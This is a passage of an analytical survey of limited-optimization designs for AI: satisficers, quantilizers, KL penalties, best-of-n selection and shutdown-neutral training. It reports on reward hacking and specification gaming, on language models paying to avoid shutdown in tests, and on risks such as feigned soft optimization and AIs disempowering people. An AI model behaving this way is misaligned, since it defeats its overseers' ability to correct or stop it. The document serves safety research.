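Suppose an AI should buy 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy 3 apples or 6. Walking gets it between 3 and 6 apples on average, and staying at home gets it none. The AI could walk with probability 5/6, buy 3 apples if it goes, and otherwise stay at home. Or it could take the bus, which gets it between 2 and 4 apples on average. If the bus arrives in time, the AI's target rises to 3.75 to make up for the times the bus is late, so it buys 3 apples with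 probability 3/4 and 6 with probability 1/4.

The algorithm provably meets its target on average if the target is feasible and the AI's model of the world is correct. But an AI tasked with restoring the Earth's average temperature could meet that target on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In the cauldron example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 4,000 buckets, and otherwise no water, averages four buckets. The algorithm is meant to avoid such gambles by choosing moderate actions, but the guarantee doesn't require them.

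*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The aspiration is a set of acceptable averages, such as 10 pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The set must be convex, meaning any mixture of two points in it is also in it. The agent picks one candidate action freely and several others that would pull the averages back in different directions. It then chooses among them at random, with probabilities that keep the averages in the set and make the free choice as likely as possible. The guarantee again requires a feasible goal and a correct model, in which the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one.

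In the allocation example, the divisions that give each good at least 15 units form a convex set, so the agent can guarantee average amounts that are acceptable on every reading. But giving all 100 units to one good chosen at random also averages 33.3 units per good, and every possible result is unacceptable on every reading. Dima and colleagues' method can avoid this because the agent can also track whether an event happens, so the designers could require a probability of at least 99% that every good gets at least 15 units.

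They could also set an upper limit on the probability of success, such as 99.9%, so that the AI has no reason to take extreme precautions. This resolves the cauldron example, but if ordinary care already succeeds 99.95% of the time, the AI has to fail on purpose now and then.

When the readings conflict, the set of divisions acceptable on at least one reading may not be convex. If three readings each require 40 units for a different good, giving everything to any one good is acceptable on one reading, but the average of those three divisions is an even split, which is acceptable on none. The designers would then have to choose a reading or find another way to state the goal.

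These agents are attractive mainly because many different plans usually meet an aspiration, so they can choose a safe one. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that resemble a default policy learned from people, or that keep the agent out of positions from which it could throw the world into disorder. They advise against optimizing such criteria fully, since that could bring back the original problem. Even simple criteria can backfire. In one example from the SatisfIA project, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples. When the project penalized extreme targets, the agent took the daily maximum of 6 on each of the first two days, though 2 a day would have been enough.

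The project also leaves open the difficulty that Armstrong raised in 2011. According to its introduction, stopping an agent from causing others to maximize is beyond the project's present scope. The project also requires a hard-coded decision algorithm that is separate from the agent's model of the world, so the agent can't be just one large neural network. The guarantees therefore don't apply to language models that learn how to make decisions during training.

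### Is it wrong to settle for less?

Philosophers disagree about whether satisficing is defensible even for people. Michael Slote argued in the 1980s that someone may reasonably choose an option that is good enough while knowing that a better one is available, as when a person who is already content declines a snack he would have enjoyed. Ben Bradley replied in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that such a view permits people to make things worse for no reason, as long as the result is good enough.

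Designers of AI can use satisficing without taking Slote's side. Bradley objects to giving up real value, but an AI's score is only a proxy for value, so turning down a higher score may avoid a worse outcome. Satisficing is needlessly wasteful only to the extent that the score accurately measures real value.

Bradley's charge also covers fewer cases if "better" is indeterminate. Suppose readings of "better" differ about how much each of three goods matters but agree that more of any good is better. An AI that could choose 50, 25 and 25 units of these goods but throws away 10 units, leaving 50, 20 and 20, has done worse on every reading, so the charge applies. If it chooses 60, 20 and 20 instead of 50, 25 and 25, it has done better on some readings and worse on others. There is then no fact about whether it passed up something better, so it can't be accused of choosing a needlessly worse option.

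A designer could therefore answer Bradley by having the AI reject any option that an available alternative beats on every reading, and accept any remaining option that is good enough. This would prevent waste but would not keep the AI away from extremes. On a reading that gives nearly all the weight to good 1, the division 90, 5 and 5 is better than any moderate one, so no moderate division beats it on every reading.

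## Can limited or random choice keep an AI away from the extremes?

In the optimistic reply, an AI picks more or less at random from the acceptable outcomes. Maximizers don't choose that way, and satisficers do only if designed to. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed to choose partly at random, in a 2016 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

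### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer needs a score and a base distribution, which gives each option a probability before any optimization. The base might be a model of how likely a person is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base and picks from it at random. With that base, it imitates the best-scoring tenth of what people do if q is 10%, and people in general if q is 100%. As q approaches zero, it approaches choosing the highest-scoring option that the base allows.

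Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this design attractive. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. It discards all but a fraction q of the base and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

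E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q.

The expected harm from a quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base if q is 10%, and at most 100 times if q is 1%. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

Designers don't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good one, even if they can't tell whether any particular apple is good. But someone who searches hard for the best-looking apple might end up choosing only among bad ones.

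The inequality suits indeterminate values well because it holds separately for the cost under each reading of those values, so designers can rely on it without choosing a reading.

However, the guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Suppose people take two actions equally often, and the score misses an effect worth +100 for one and −100 for the other. People lose nothing on average, but a quantilizer with q at 50% loses 100 every time if the harmful action scores higher. Carey shows that if the value missing from the score has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or pure optimization offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. With no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Carey argues in *When to use quantilization* that firm limits are unrealistic, because actions can bring astronomical benefits or harms. An optimist can avoid the problem by assigning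 a cost of 1 to unacceptable outcomes and 0 to all others, so that the guarantee applies to the chance of an unacceptable outcome.

### A quantilizer in the allocation example

Suppose the base distribution is uniform over the divisions that are acceptable on at least one reading, namely those that give every good at least 5 units. The score is the amount of good 1. The top fraction q then consists of the divisions that give good 1 at least 90 − 85√q units.

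| q | Least amount of good 1 | Average amount of good 1 | Chance that the pick is acceptable on every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 33.3 | 41.9% |
| 77.9% | 15 | 40.0 | 53.8% |
| 50% | 29.9 | 49.9 | 44.5% |
| 25% | 47.5 | 61.7 | 28.0% |
| 10% | 63.1 | 72.1 | 6.6% |
| 5% | 71.0 | 77.3 | 0% |

A little optimization helps because it removes divisions that give good 1 too little. Further optimization takes units from the other goods. When q is below about 5.5%, good 1 always gets more than 70 units, so goods 2 and 3 can't both have 15. Every pick is still acceptable on some reading, but so is the division of 90, 5 and 5 that a maximizer restricted to this base would choose.

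The guarantee is of little use here because the base fails to satisfy every reading 58.1% of the time. The limit on the quantilizer's failure rate is therefore 58.1% divided by q, which is above 100% when q is below 58.1%. The respectable result at 50% comes from this particular score, and another score could do much worse.

With a better base that fails only 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q at 10% fails at most 10% of the time. Suppose 99% of the base is spread evenly over the divisions acceptable on every reading, and the remaining 1% is the division 90, 5 and 5. The top tenth includes all of that 1%, so the quantilizer fails exactly 10% of the time. When it succeeds, it gives good 1 an average of 58.9 units, compared with 33.3 when the base succeeds. If q is 1%, the quantilizer always chooses 90, 5 and 5.

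A quantilizer can therefore improve on good behaviour without losing all of its safety, but someone has to supply the good behaviour first.

### Letting reliability set the strength of optimization

The best size for q depends on how far designers can trust the score. Suppose they know only that, averaged over the base, the score overstates the real value of a division by at most k units. In the worst case, all of the error lies in the top fraction q, and the quantilizer loses k/q. With the uniform base above, the value it can guarantee is its average score minus k/q.

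| Average overstatement k | q with the best guarantee | Value guaranteed | Value guaranteed by imitating the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 77.1 | 33.2 |
| 1 | 10.8% | 62.1 | 32.3 |
| 5 | 31.5% | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 49.9% | 29.9 | 23.3 |

The more reliable the score, the harder the agent can safely optimize. If k is above about 28, the agent does best by copying the base. A pure maximizer has no guarantee for any k above zero, because all of the error could be in the one division it picks.

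Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) develops this idea for AIs that learn what people want from examples. Gillen credits Taylor with an earlier proof that a quantilizer is always the best choice when designers have a limit on the average error, as in the table. In Gillen's version, the AI learns a probability distribution over utility functions instead of a single score. It also has a generalization bound, an upper limit on its average error in situations like those it trained on. Developers can estimate this bound by testing the system on examples not used in training.

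The AI then considers every utility function compatible with the bound and chooses the mixture of plans with the highest worst-case value. If it moves too far from ordinary plans, the bound becomes less informative and the worst-case value falls, so it stops. The result is often exactly a quantilizer. In some of Gillen's simulations, the AI also avoids the very top of the ranking, where the value estimates are too noisy to trust.

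Such an AI would optimize less in unfamiliar territory. Gillen thinks developers could therefore give it a narrow task, such as running an experiment, without describing everything else that people value. It would still have to recognize when it didn't know how good an outcome was, but he expects this to be much easier to learn than human values. A simple rule could be enough, such as having the AI become less certain the further a situation is from its training data. This approach comes closest to a technical version of the optimistic reply, because a goal that is accurate only about ordinary plans could be good enough.

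Gillen assumes that people have a true utility function. One commenter objected that there may be no such thing, and another worried that the AI would treat human values as a fact to discover and become certain that it had found them. Gillen replied that the distribution stays fixed once the AI is in use, and that the AI uses it only to find a worst case. This answers the worry about certainty. It also suggests how the method might work without a true utility function, since an AI could guard against the worst of several readings of human values in the same way, provided its distribution includes all of them.

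He admits several limits:

- People can only provide training examples of outcomes they are able to judge, and the bound gives little useful information about situations that never occur in training.
- Using a lot of optimization requires very high certainty about value, so the method would strongly limit what an AI could do until methods for learning values improve.
- Training might produce an AI that only pretends to optimize gently.
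- The AI might build a successor that maximizes.

Generalization bounds can also be very loose. Gillen cites one that guarantees an error of at most about 16% for a system that recognizes handwritten digits, though the actual error is around 1.8%. An AI that relied on such a bound would be much more cautious than necessary.

A commenter made the more basic criticism that almost any way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst case, so being optimal in this sense is a weak reason to choose a method. The assumed worst case also has to resemble the errors that developers should fear.

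### Quantilizers in three simple games

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with faulty scores. In a driving task, a car in a valley had to reach the finish quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In a walking task, the score rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward. In a pinball game, players could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. He trained quantilizers to imitate the best-scoring human attempts, and compared them with agents that imitated all the attempts and with agents that maximized the score.

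The maximizers got high scores but performed badly in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot fell over and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers every time.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In the walking task, a quantilizer with q at 1% clearly beat imitation, but those with a larger q gained little, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators. Oddly, quantilizing worked best in a task where the theory offers no guarantee, and was unimpressive in pinball, where the theory does offer one. One reason may be that the agents only approximated a quantilizer, since they learned from a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. In the walking task, for example, a q of 1% leaves only about 38 of 3,835 attempts to imitate.

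These results fit the advice in Carey's post, which recommends quantilizing when some fairly common actions do much better than average, and imitation otherwise. They are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour prevents crude exploitation of a score, but weaker evidence that quantilizing adds much beyond that.

### What the guarantee depends on

#### A trustworthy base

MIRI acknowledges that the approach depends on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. A uniform distribution over all possible plans would not work, because nearly all of them achieve nothing and the quantilizer would need a tiny q to find a useful one. A model of human behaviour is more promising, but people sometimes do terrible things, and the quantilizer may make these 1/q times as likely. There is also no record of what people do with the powers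 an advanced AI might have, such as control of a galaxy, so the model's predictions would be guesses in the cases where interpretations of human values disagree most.

#### Many decisions

The guarantee covers only one choice, so an agent that quantilizes each choice separately can end up doing something very unusual. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and people take each step 10% of the time, independently. They complete the whole plan once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with q at 10% that chooses each step separately could take every step with certainty, if each one has the highest score. If it ranks whole plans instead, it completes this one at most once in a billion attempts.

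Ranking whole plans is hard when an agent has to react to events. Gillen suggests choosing steps one at a time while tracking how unusual the plan is becoming. A commenter doubted that plans often divide neatly enough for this, and Gillen agreed that it might be difficult. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to long series of decisions with an efficient algorithm. But it builds on an approach that assumes the harms of separate decisions are independent. The ten-step plan violates that assumption because its harm comes from the combination of steps.

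#### Successors that maximize

A threshold satisficer can meet its target by handing control to a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer has less reason to do this, because maximizing isn't generally a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer will also rarely delegate to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. If that probability is one in a million, a quantilizer with q at 10% delegates at most once in 100,000 times. But *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

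Both points are right, and which matters more depends on the base distribution. Few people would hand control of their affairs to a maximizer, but machine-learning engineers routinely train systems to score as highly as possible. A quantilizer that imitated engineers might often train such systems too. Gillen's best guess at a remedy is a penalty for plans that gain much more power than expected.

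#### Usefulness

A quantilizer gives up some benefits of optimization along with the risks. Gillen suggests, as a very rough guide that he warns readers not to trust, that a quantilizer with q at 0.1% is about as intelligent as the smartest person in a thousand. A quantilizer needs a q of about a millionth to do something that people would manage once in a million attempts, and under the guarantee, harm could then be up to a million times as likely as in the base distribution. Keeping the chance of harm to at most 1% would require a base distribution that causes harm at most once in 100 million attempts. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people can already do fairly well.

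Developers would also be tempted to reduce q. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until a failure that may be sudden. In the allocation example, the average amount of good 1 rises steadily from 33 to 77 units as q falls, so anyone watching only the score would see only improvement. Gillen hopes people will interfere less with a q derived from a measured error than with one picked by hand.

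### Limited optimization in language models

Developers already use best-of-n sampling, which is similar to a quantilizer. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n that the model draws, so it becomes at most n times as likely as before. Best-of-10 therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q at 10%, although it is usually milder. In the allocation example with the uniform base, best-of-10 has a 17.6% chance of making a choice that is acceptable on every reading, compared with 6.6% for the quantilizer.

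In reinforcement learning, developers more often subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The language model is trained to maximize

E[U] − β × KL,

where U is the proxy score, KL is the divergence from the original model and β sets the size of the penalty. This differs from quantilizing in an important way. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single answer can become, whereas the KL divergence is an average, and an average can stay small while a few rare answers become vastly more likely.

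Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can defeat the penalty completely. They treat the proxy as the true value plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose the error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A model that produces them once in 10,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its expected score by at least 100. But its KL divergence from the original is less than 0.002, so the penalty is tiny. A quantilizer with q at 10% could make such answers at most ten times as likely, or one in 100 billion.

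Kwa and colleagues show that the score can rise without limit while true value stays no better than the original model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, but it is a catastrophe only if the rare answers do great harm.

If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, true value rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues find the same split when an agent picks at random from all options above a rising threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, the average value of its picks falls back to the average across all options, while with light-tailed errors it grows without limit. So whether a random choice among high scorers is worthwhile depends partly on how the score's errors are distributed.

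Even light-tailed errors can make strong selection useless if they are not independent of an answer's quality. In one of their examples, a score is perfectly accurate about very good and very bad answers but noisy about mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still go to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so strong selection leaves people no better off than no selection.

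To see which kind of error is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. The scores of tens of thousands of texts looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with exceptionally high scores, but using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. They couldn't search every possible text, and they warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, as profit from trading shares is. Developers could cap such a reward, but the agent would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

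If the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, they should not produce the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely aren't independent, so answers that exploit the reward model also tend to be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

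#### Choosing less sharply among answers

Developers can also limit optimization when a model is already in use. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n with a softer version, which draws n answers and picks answer i with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × score of answer i).

If λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and if λ is very large, the best-scoring one nearly always wins. The paper also introduces best-of-Poisson, in which n is random and which comes very close to the ideal trade-off between score and KL divergence. Finding that ideal exactly would take too much computation.

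Khalaf and colleagues argue that if an answer's true quality rises and then falls with its proxy score, the true quality of the selected answers either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once. A more irregular relationship could produce several peaks. When there is one peak, developers can look for it with the paper's method, HedgeTune, which uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the strength at which more selection stops helping.

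In a first test, they made the proxy correct except for the top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. Starting from about 50 samples, choosing with the best λ raised average quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-n. They then used proxies trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the comparisons were mislabelled. When strong selection lowered quality, the softer method held it at its peak. The best λ was zero, which means ignoring the score, when the proxy was wrong throughout.

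The drawback is that choosing q requires a sample of true scores, which developers can get from an expensive judge for ordinary answers but not for outcomes that nobody can evaluate. If values are indeterminate, each reading of them also has its own best q. In the allocation example, every pick satisfies the 5-unit minimum, so the best q for that reading is as small as possible, while the best q for the 15-unit minimum is 77.9%. Developers who want success on every reading would have to tune q for the strictest one.

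Later results are more modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Soft selection among 75 candidate actions raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points at good settings, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every type of error, so choosing a setting still requires knowing what kind of error to expect.

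Another approach, used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is to lower the scores of answers that are unlike typical ones, without changing the reward model. This resembles Gillen's proposal that an AI should become less certain as it moves away from familiar cases. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that weaker optimization does not fix an unreliable score, and recommends both limiting how far a model can move and changing the reward itself. The allocation example supports this warning, because when the score counts only good 1, no choice of q satisfies every reading more than 53.8% of the time.

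### Training agents to choose at random

The philosopher Elliott Thornley and his colleagues use random choice for a different purpose, to stop agents from resisting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains why resistance is hard to avoid. Thornley considers an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off button. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, including that its preferences are transitive, it acts to bring about whichever result it prefers overall. It prevents shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, and causes shutdown if it thinks being off would be better.

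Thornley proposes giving up the axiom of completeness. The agent has preferences between courses of action that last equally long, but none between courses that last for different times. It can therefore try to do its job well for as long as it runs. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* argues that such an agent plausibly won't spend resources on changing how long it runs. The missing preference resembles the person's attitude to the law and the clarinet, except that developers create this gap on purpose.

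In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues train agents this way by reducing the reward for a length the agent has already chosen often, so it earns more by varying the length at random. They found that simple agents moving around small grids learned both to pursue their goals effectively at each length and to choose randomly between lengths.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Thornley and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more capable agents and to language models. On new tasks, agents trained with the method pursued their goals more effectively than agents with an ordinary reward, by 11% under one standard algorithm and 18% under another, so the random choice did not make them less useful. A language model got the maximum score for usefulness and nearly the maximum for choosing randomly between lengths.

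The most informative test let language models pay to influence when they would shut down, a situation unlike their training. Cullen and colleagues report that training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for the Qwen model and from 53% to 0% for the Llama model.

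The habit clearly carried over to a new setting, but a 0.30 probability of paying is still high for a safety measure. Over ten independent choices like this, the Qwen model would have a 97% chance of paying at least once. A model that always took its most likely option would pay far less often, but developers would then have to check that it still varied the length.

This training limits what an agent does about its own shutdown, but it doesn't make the agent moderate in anything else, because at each length the agent still pursues its goal as effectively as it can. Extending random choice to every pair of options that readings rank differently wouldn't be enough either. If each good gets almost all the weight on some reading, no division of the full 100 units beats another on every reading, so the agent would choose at random from the whole triangle, including the extremes.

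## Can an AI be built to treat questions of value as undecided?

Designers could give an AI many readings of human values instead of a single proxy. The AI would then need a rule for what to do when the readings disagree. Decision theorists have studied such rules for a related problem, in which an agent knows what it values but can't settle on one set of probabilities. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three of these rules using an example that also applies to conflicting readings of human values.

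### Rules for choosing when readings disagree

Suppose only two goods matter. An AI can give 100 units to good 1, 100 units to good 2, or 40 units to each, because dividing the resources wastes 20 units. The value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the two goods, but the weight on good 1 could be anything from 25% to 75%, depending on the reading of human values. Giving everything to one good is then worth between 25 and 75, while the compromise is worth 40 on every reading. The table also includes the standard that an outcome must be acceptable on every reading, with 30 as the threshold for acceptable value.

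| The AI may choose an option if | 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 | 40 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is acceptable on every reading | No | No | Yes |
| Its value on its worst reading is the highest available (maximin) | No | No | Yes |
| It is the best option on at least one reading (E-admissibility) | Yes | Yes | No |
| No other option beats it on every reading (maximality) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The philosopher Isaac Levi, one of the paper's authors, proposed E-admissibility in the 1970s. It allows an AI to choose only options that are best on some admissible reading of human values. That seems to suit indeterminate values, but it rules out the compromise, which is not best on any reading, and leaves only the two extremes. Levi's full theory then chooses among the remaining options by other considerations, such as how bad each could be, but this can't restore the compromise, and both extremes could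 be worth as little as 25. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) also discusses maximax, which ranks options by their most favourable case and would choose an extreme too.

In the allocation example, the divisions that E-admissibility permits depend on the readings. Suppose there are three readings, each giving 60% of the weight to a different good and 20% to each of the others. If value is a weighted sum, the AI may give all 100 units to any one good, but may not choose any division in between. If returns are logarithmic, it may give 60 units to any one good and 20 to each of the others. These three divisions are more moderate, but they are still separate points. The permitted divisions form a solid region, with these three as its corners, only if every intermediate set of weights is also admissible.

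E-admissibility permits every outcome that is acceptable on some reading only if all the outcomes acceptable on a given reading tie for best on that reading. An optimist who expects a permissive rule to leave a broad region of moderate outcomes is therefore assuming such ties, and the assumption fails for any reading on which more of a good is always better.

Maximality permits the compromise only if the AI can't decide by flipping a coin. A coin flip between the two extremes is worth 50 on average on every reading, which beats the compromise, even though either result leaves one good with nothing. Schervish and colleagues cite Peter Walley's theorem that maximality permits exactly the same options as E-admissibility if an AI can mix its options in this way and the range of readings is continuous and includes its end points.

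Maximin also favours the coin flip. But once the coin has landed on good 1, giving everything to good 1 could be worth only 25, so the AI would rather switch to the compromise. Schervish and colleagues warn that rules like maximin lead to this kind of incoherence when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Designers could avoid the problem by applying the rule to final outcomes instead of averages.

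Another weakness of maximin is that it needs a common scale to compare readings. The original example has one because only the probabilities vary. Suppose the only readings are the two at the ends of the range, and someone halves all the numbers on the one that favours good 1. That reading still ranks the options in the same order, but the worst value of the compromise is now 20, while the worst value of giving everything to good 1 is still 25. The AI therefore gives everything to good 1.

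Maximin can also choose an outcome that is unacceptable on every reading. If there are 100 units to divide among three goods, and each of three readings requires 40 units for a different good, maximin gives each good about 33, which is too little on every reading. A split of 40, 40 and 20 would have been acceptable on two.

### How much has to stay undecided?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a utility function at all. Eckersley starts from proofs in population ethics that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a few very plausible conditions. The simplest one he discusses, by Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows:

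1. Take a small, very happy population. Making its members even happier, and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, does not make things worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same very low welfare, slightly above that of the added people.
3. It is better still if everyone's welfare then rises a little but remains very low.
4. Some very happy population is at least as good as any population with very low welfare.

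The first three steps imply that the final population is better than the original one, and the fourth implies that it isn't.

An AI can escape the contradiction by leaving some of these comparisons undecided. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two undecided, because if it left only one, the others would form a chain that settled it. Alternatively, the AI could give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a circle of n comparisons, at least one must be 1/n or more.

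These are lower limits on how much an AI must leave open to respect all the conditions. They don't apply to someone who rejects one of the conditions, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a rejection into an AI while people disagree so much about it. Learning values from people wouldn't remove the problem, since their answers to a series of questions could be circular in the same way.

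An AI that leaves comparisons undecided still needs a way to choose what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, look harder for a clearly better one or do research to break the tie, but he considers none of these ideal. Probabilities make it easier to act, since an AI could take the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next option's by some margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. But assigning a probability that one outcome is better most naturally suggests that there is a correct ranking that nobody knows.

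Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception could be broad. An AI that can't decide how to divide 100 units of resources may still be sure that 1,000 would be better, because more resources help under every interpretation of its objectives. Anyone who keeps the AI from getting those resources then threatens a wide range of objectives, so uncertainty would give the AI little reason not to disempower them.

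### Recognizing a hard choice

An AI can ask for help with a hard choice only if it notices that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current agents can't do this because they are optimizers. An agent that adds up its objectives with fixed weights always finds one option better or the two equal. An agent that uses Pareto optimization keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. It doesn't have to rank these options, but it also can't tell hard choices from easy ones. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, although choosing between them is easy.

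An agent that spreads its probabilities evenly over its options isn't necessarily facing a hard choice either, because the options could be equal or the agent could be unsure of the facts. Chatbots can say that a choice is hard, but Wang thinks they are predicting what a person would say and not weighing the options themselves. That may not matter much for safety, since a system that reliably flagged the choices people find hard would be useful however it did so. Wang's stronger objection is the practical one that there is little data to train such a system on, because records of what people chose rarely show whether they had a preference, were indifferent or picked arbitrarily. Thornley and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between running for different lengths of time. These agents may be a partial exception to Wang's claim, but their designers chose in advance which comparisons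 to leave open.

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option if every model scores it higher, is indifferent if every model scores the options equally, and flags a hard choice if the models conflict. Suppose one model weights the three goods at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and another weights them at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The first model scores a division of 50, 30 and 20 units at 35, and a division of 30, 50 and 20 at 33. The second model reverses these scores, so the agent flags the choice. Adding one unit of good 1 to the first division leaves the models in conflict, just as a slightly higher salary doesn't settle the choice between law and the clarinet. Adding seven units resolves the conflict, because both models then score that division higher.

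Wang presents this as a concept and hasn't tested it. Too narrow a spread of weights would hide hard choices, and too wide a spread would make almost every choice hard. The models could also share an error. If they all left out good 3, for example, the agent would not identify giving it nothing as a hard choice.

### Filtering options before choosing

Another approach is to rule out some options and let the AI choose among the rest. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a system that simulates many possible futures for each policy an AI might follow, varying the circumstances and the weights on people's values. An institution sets limits on how often a policy may break the institution's rules and how severe the worst losses may be. The AI follows the policy with the highest expected utility among those within these limits. If no policy is within them, the AI hands the decision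 to a person or does nothing.

In Duffey's worked example, conditions have a 2% chance of turning permanently bad at each of 20 steps. A bold policy and a cautious one have similar average scores, 8.75 and 8.87, but the bold one breaks a limit on total losses in 7.8% of simulations and the cautious one in 2.0%. Policies with similar averages can therefore differ greatly in risk. But the cautious policy has the higher average, so a system that simply maximized the average would have chosen it anyway. The example also keeps people's values fixed, so it doesn't test what the system would do when those values are undecided.

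The proposal's main contribution is to separate the limits from the score, so that an institution can set the limits openly and revise them without retraining the AI. It helps less with indeterminate values, because a probability distribution over weights treats values as unknown rather than undecided. "Admissible" here means within the risk limits and is unrelated to Levi's rule. The AI also still maximizes within the limits, so it can choose an option right at the limit. Suppose the minimum in the allocation example is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15 units, and the institution tolerates a 10% chance of failure. An AI that maximizes good 1 will choose 72, 14 and 14, which carries the full 10% chance of failure.

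In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a "moral permissibility" design, in which an AI would do what humanity would want after ideal reflection, as long as this was morally permissible. People's preferences would decide among the permissible options. This leaves plenty of room if morality permits many different futures, but some moral theories permit only the best one. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes Bostrom's example of a hedonistic theory on which an action is permissible only if no other would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then have to convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organized to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, and everyone would probably die. Such a theory permits only extreme outcomes and leaves almost nothing for people's preferences to decide.

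Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for people and leave the other hundred billion galaxies to hedonium. This would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure. Haggstrom shares this preference but doubts that it is consistent with caring greatly about morality. He argues that the other galaxies are the same either way, so the decision concerns only the Milky Way, where 10²⁴ beings might thrive instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), an online reading group on the book, one participant welcomed the idea of giving different moral views their own galaxies, but said that if one view valued noble struggle and this created more suffering than happiness, a negative utilitarian would object wherever it happened.

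If morality is indeterminate, Bostrom's filter could require an action to be permissible on at least one reading of morality, or on every reading. Hedonium would pass the first test, but people's preferences would then probably rule it out. It would fail the second, because many readings forbid killing everyone. But if one of the readings is the hedonistic theory, which permits only hedonium, everything else would fail the second test too.

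### When every option is forbidden

Requiring a plan to be acceptable on every reading of human values can rule out nearly every plan. If a plan has a 95% chance of being acceptable on each reading, independently of the others, its chance of being acceptable on all of them is 36% with 20 readings and 0.6% with 100. Real readings overlap, so the actual chances would be higher, but a single unusual reading can still rule out every plan.

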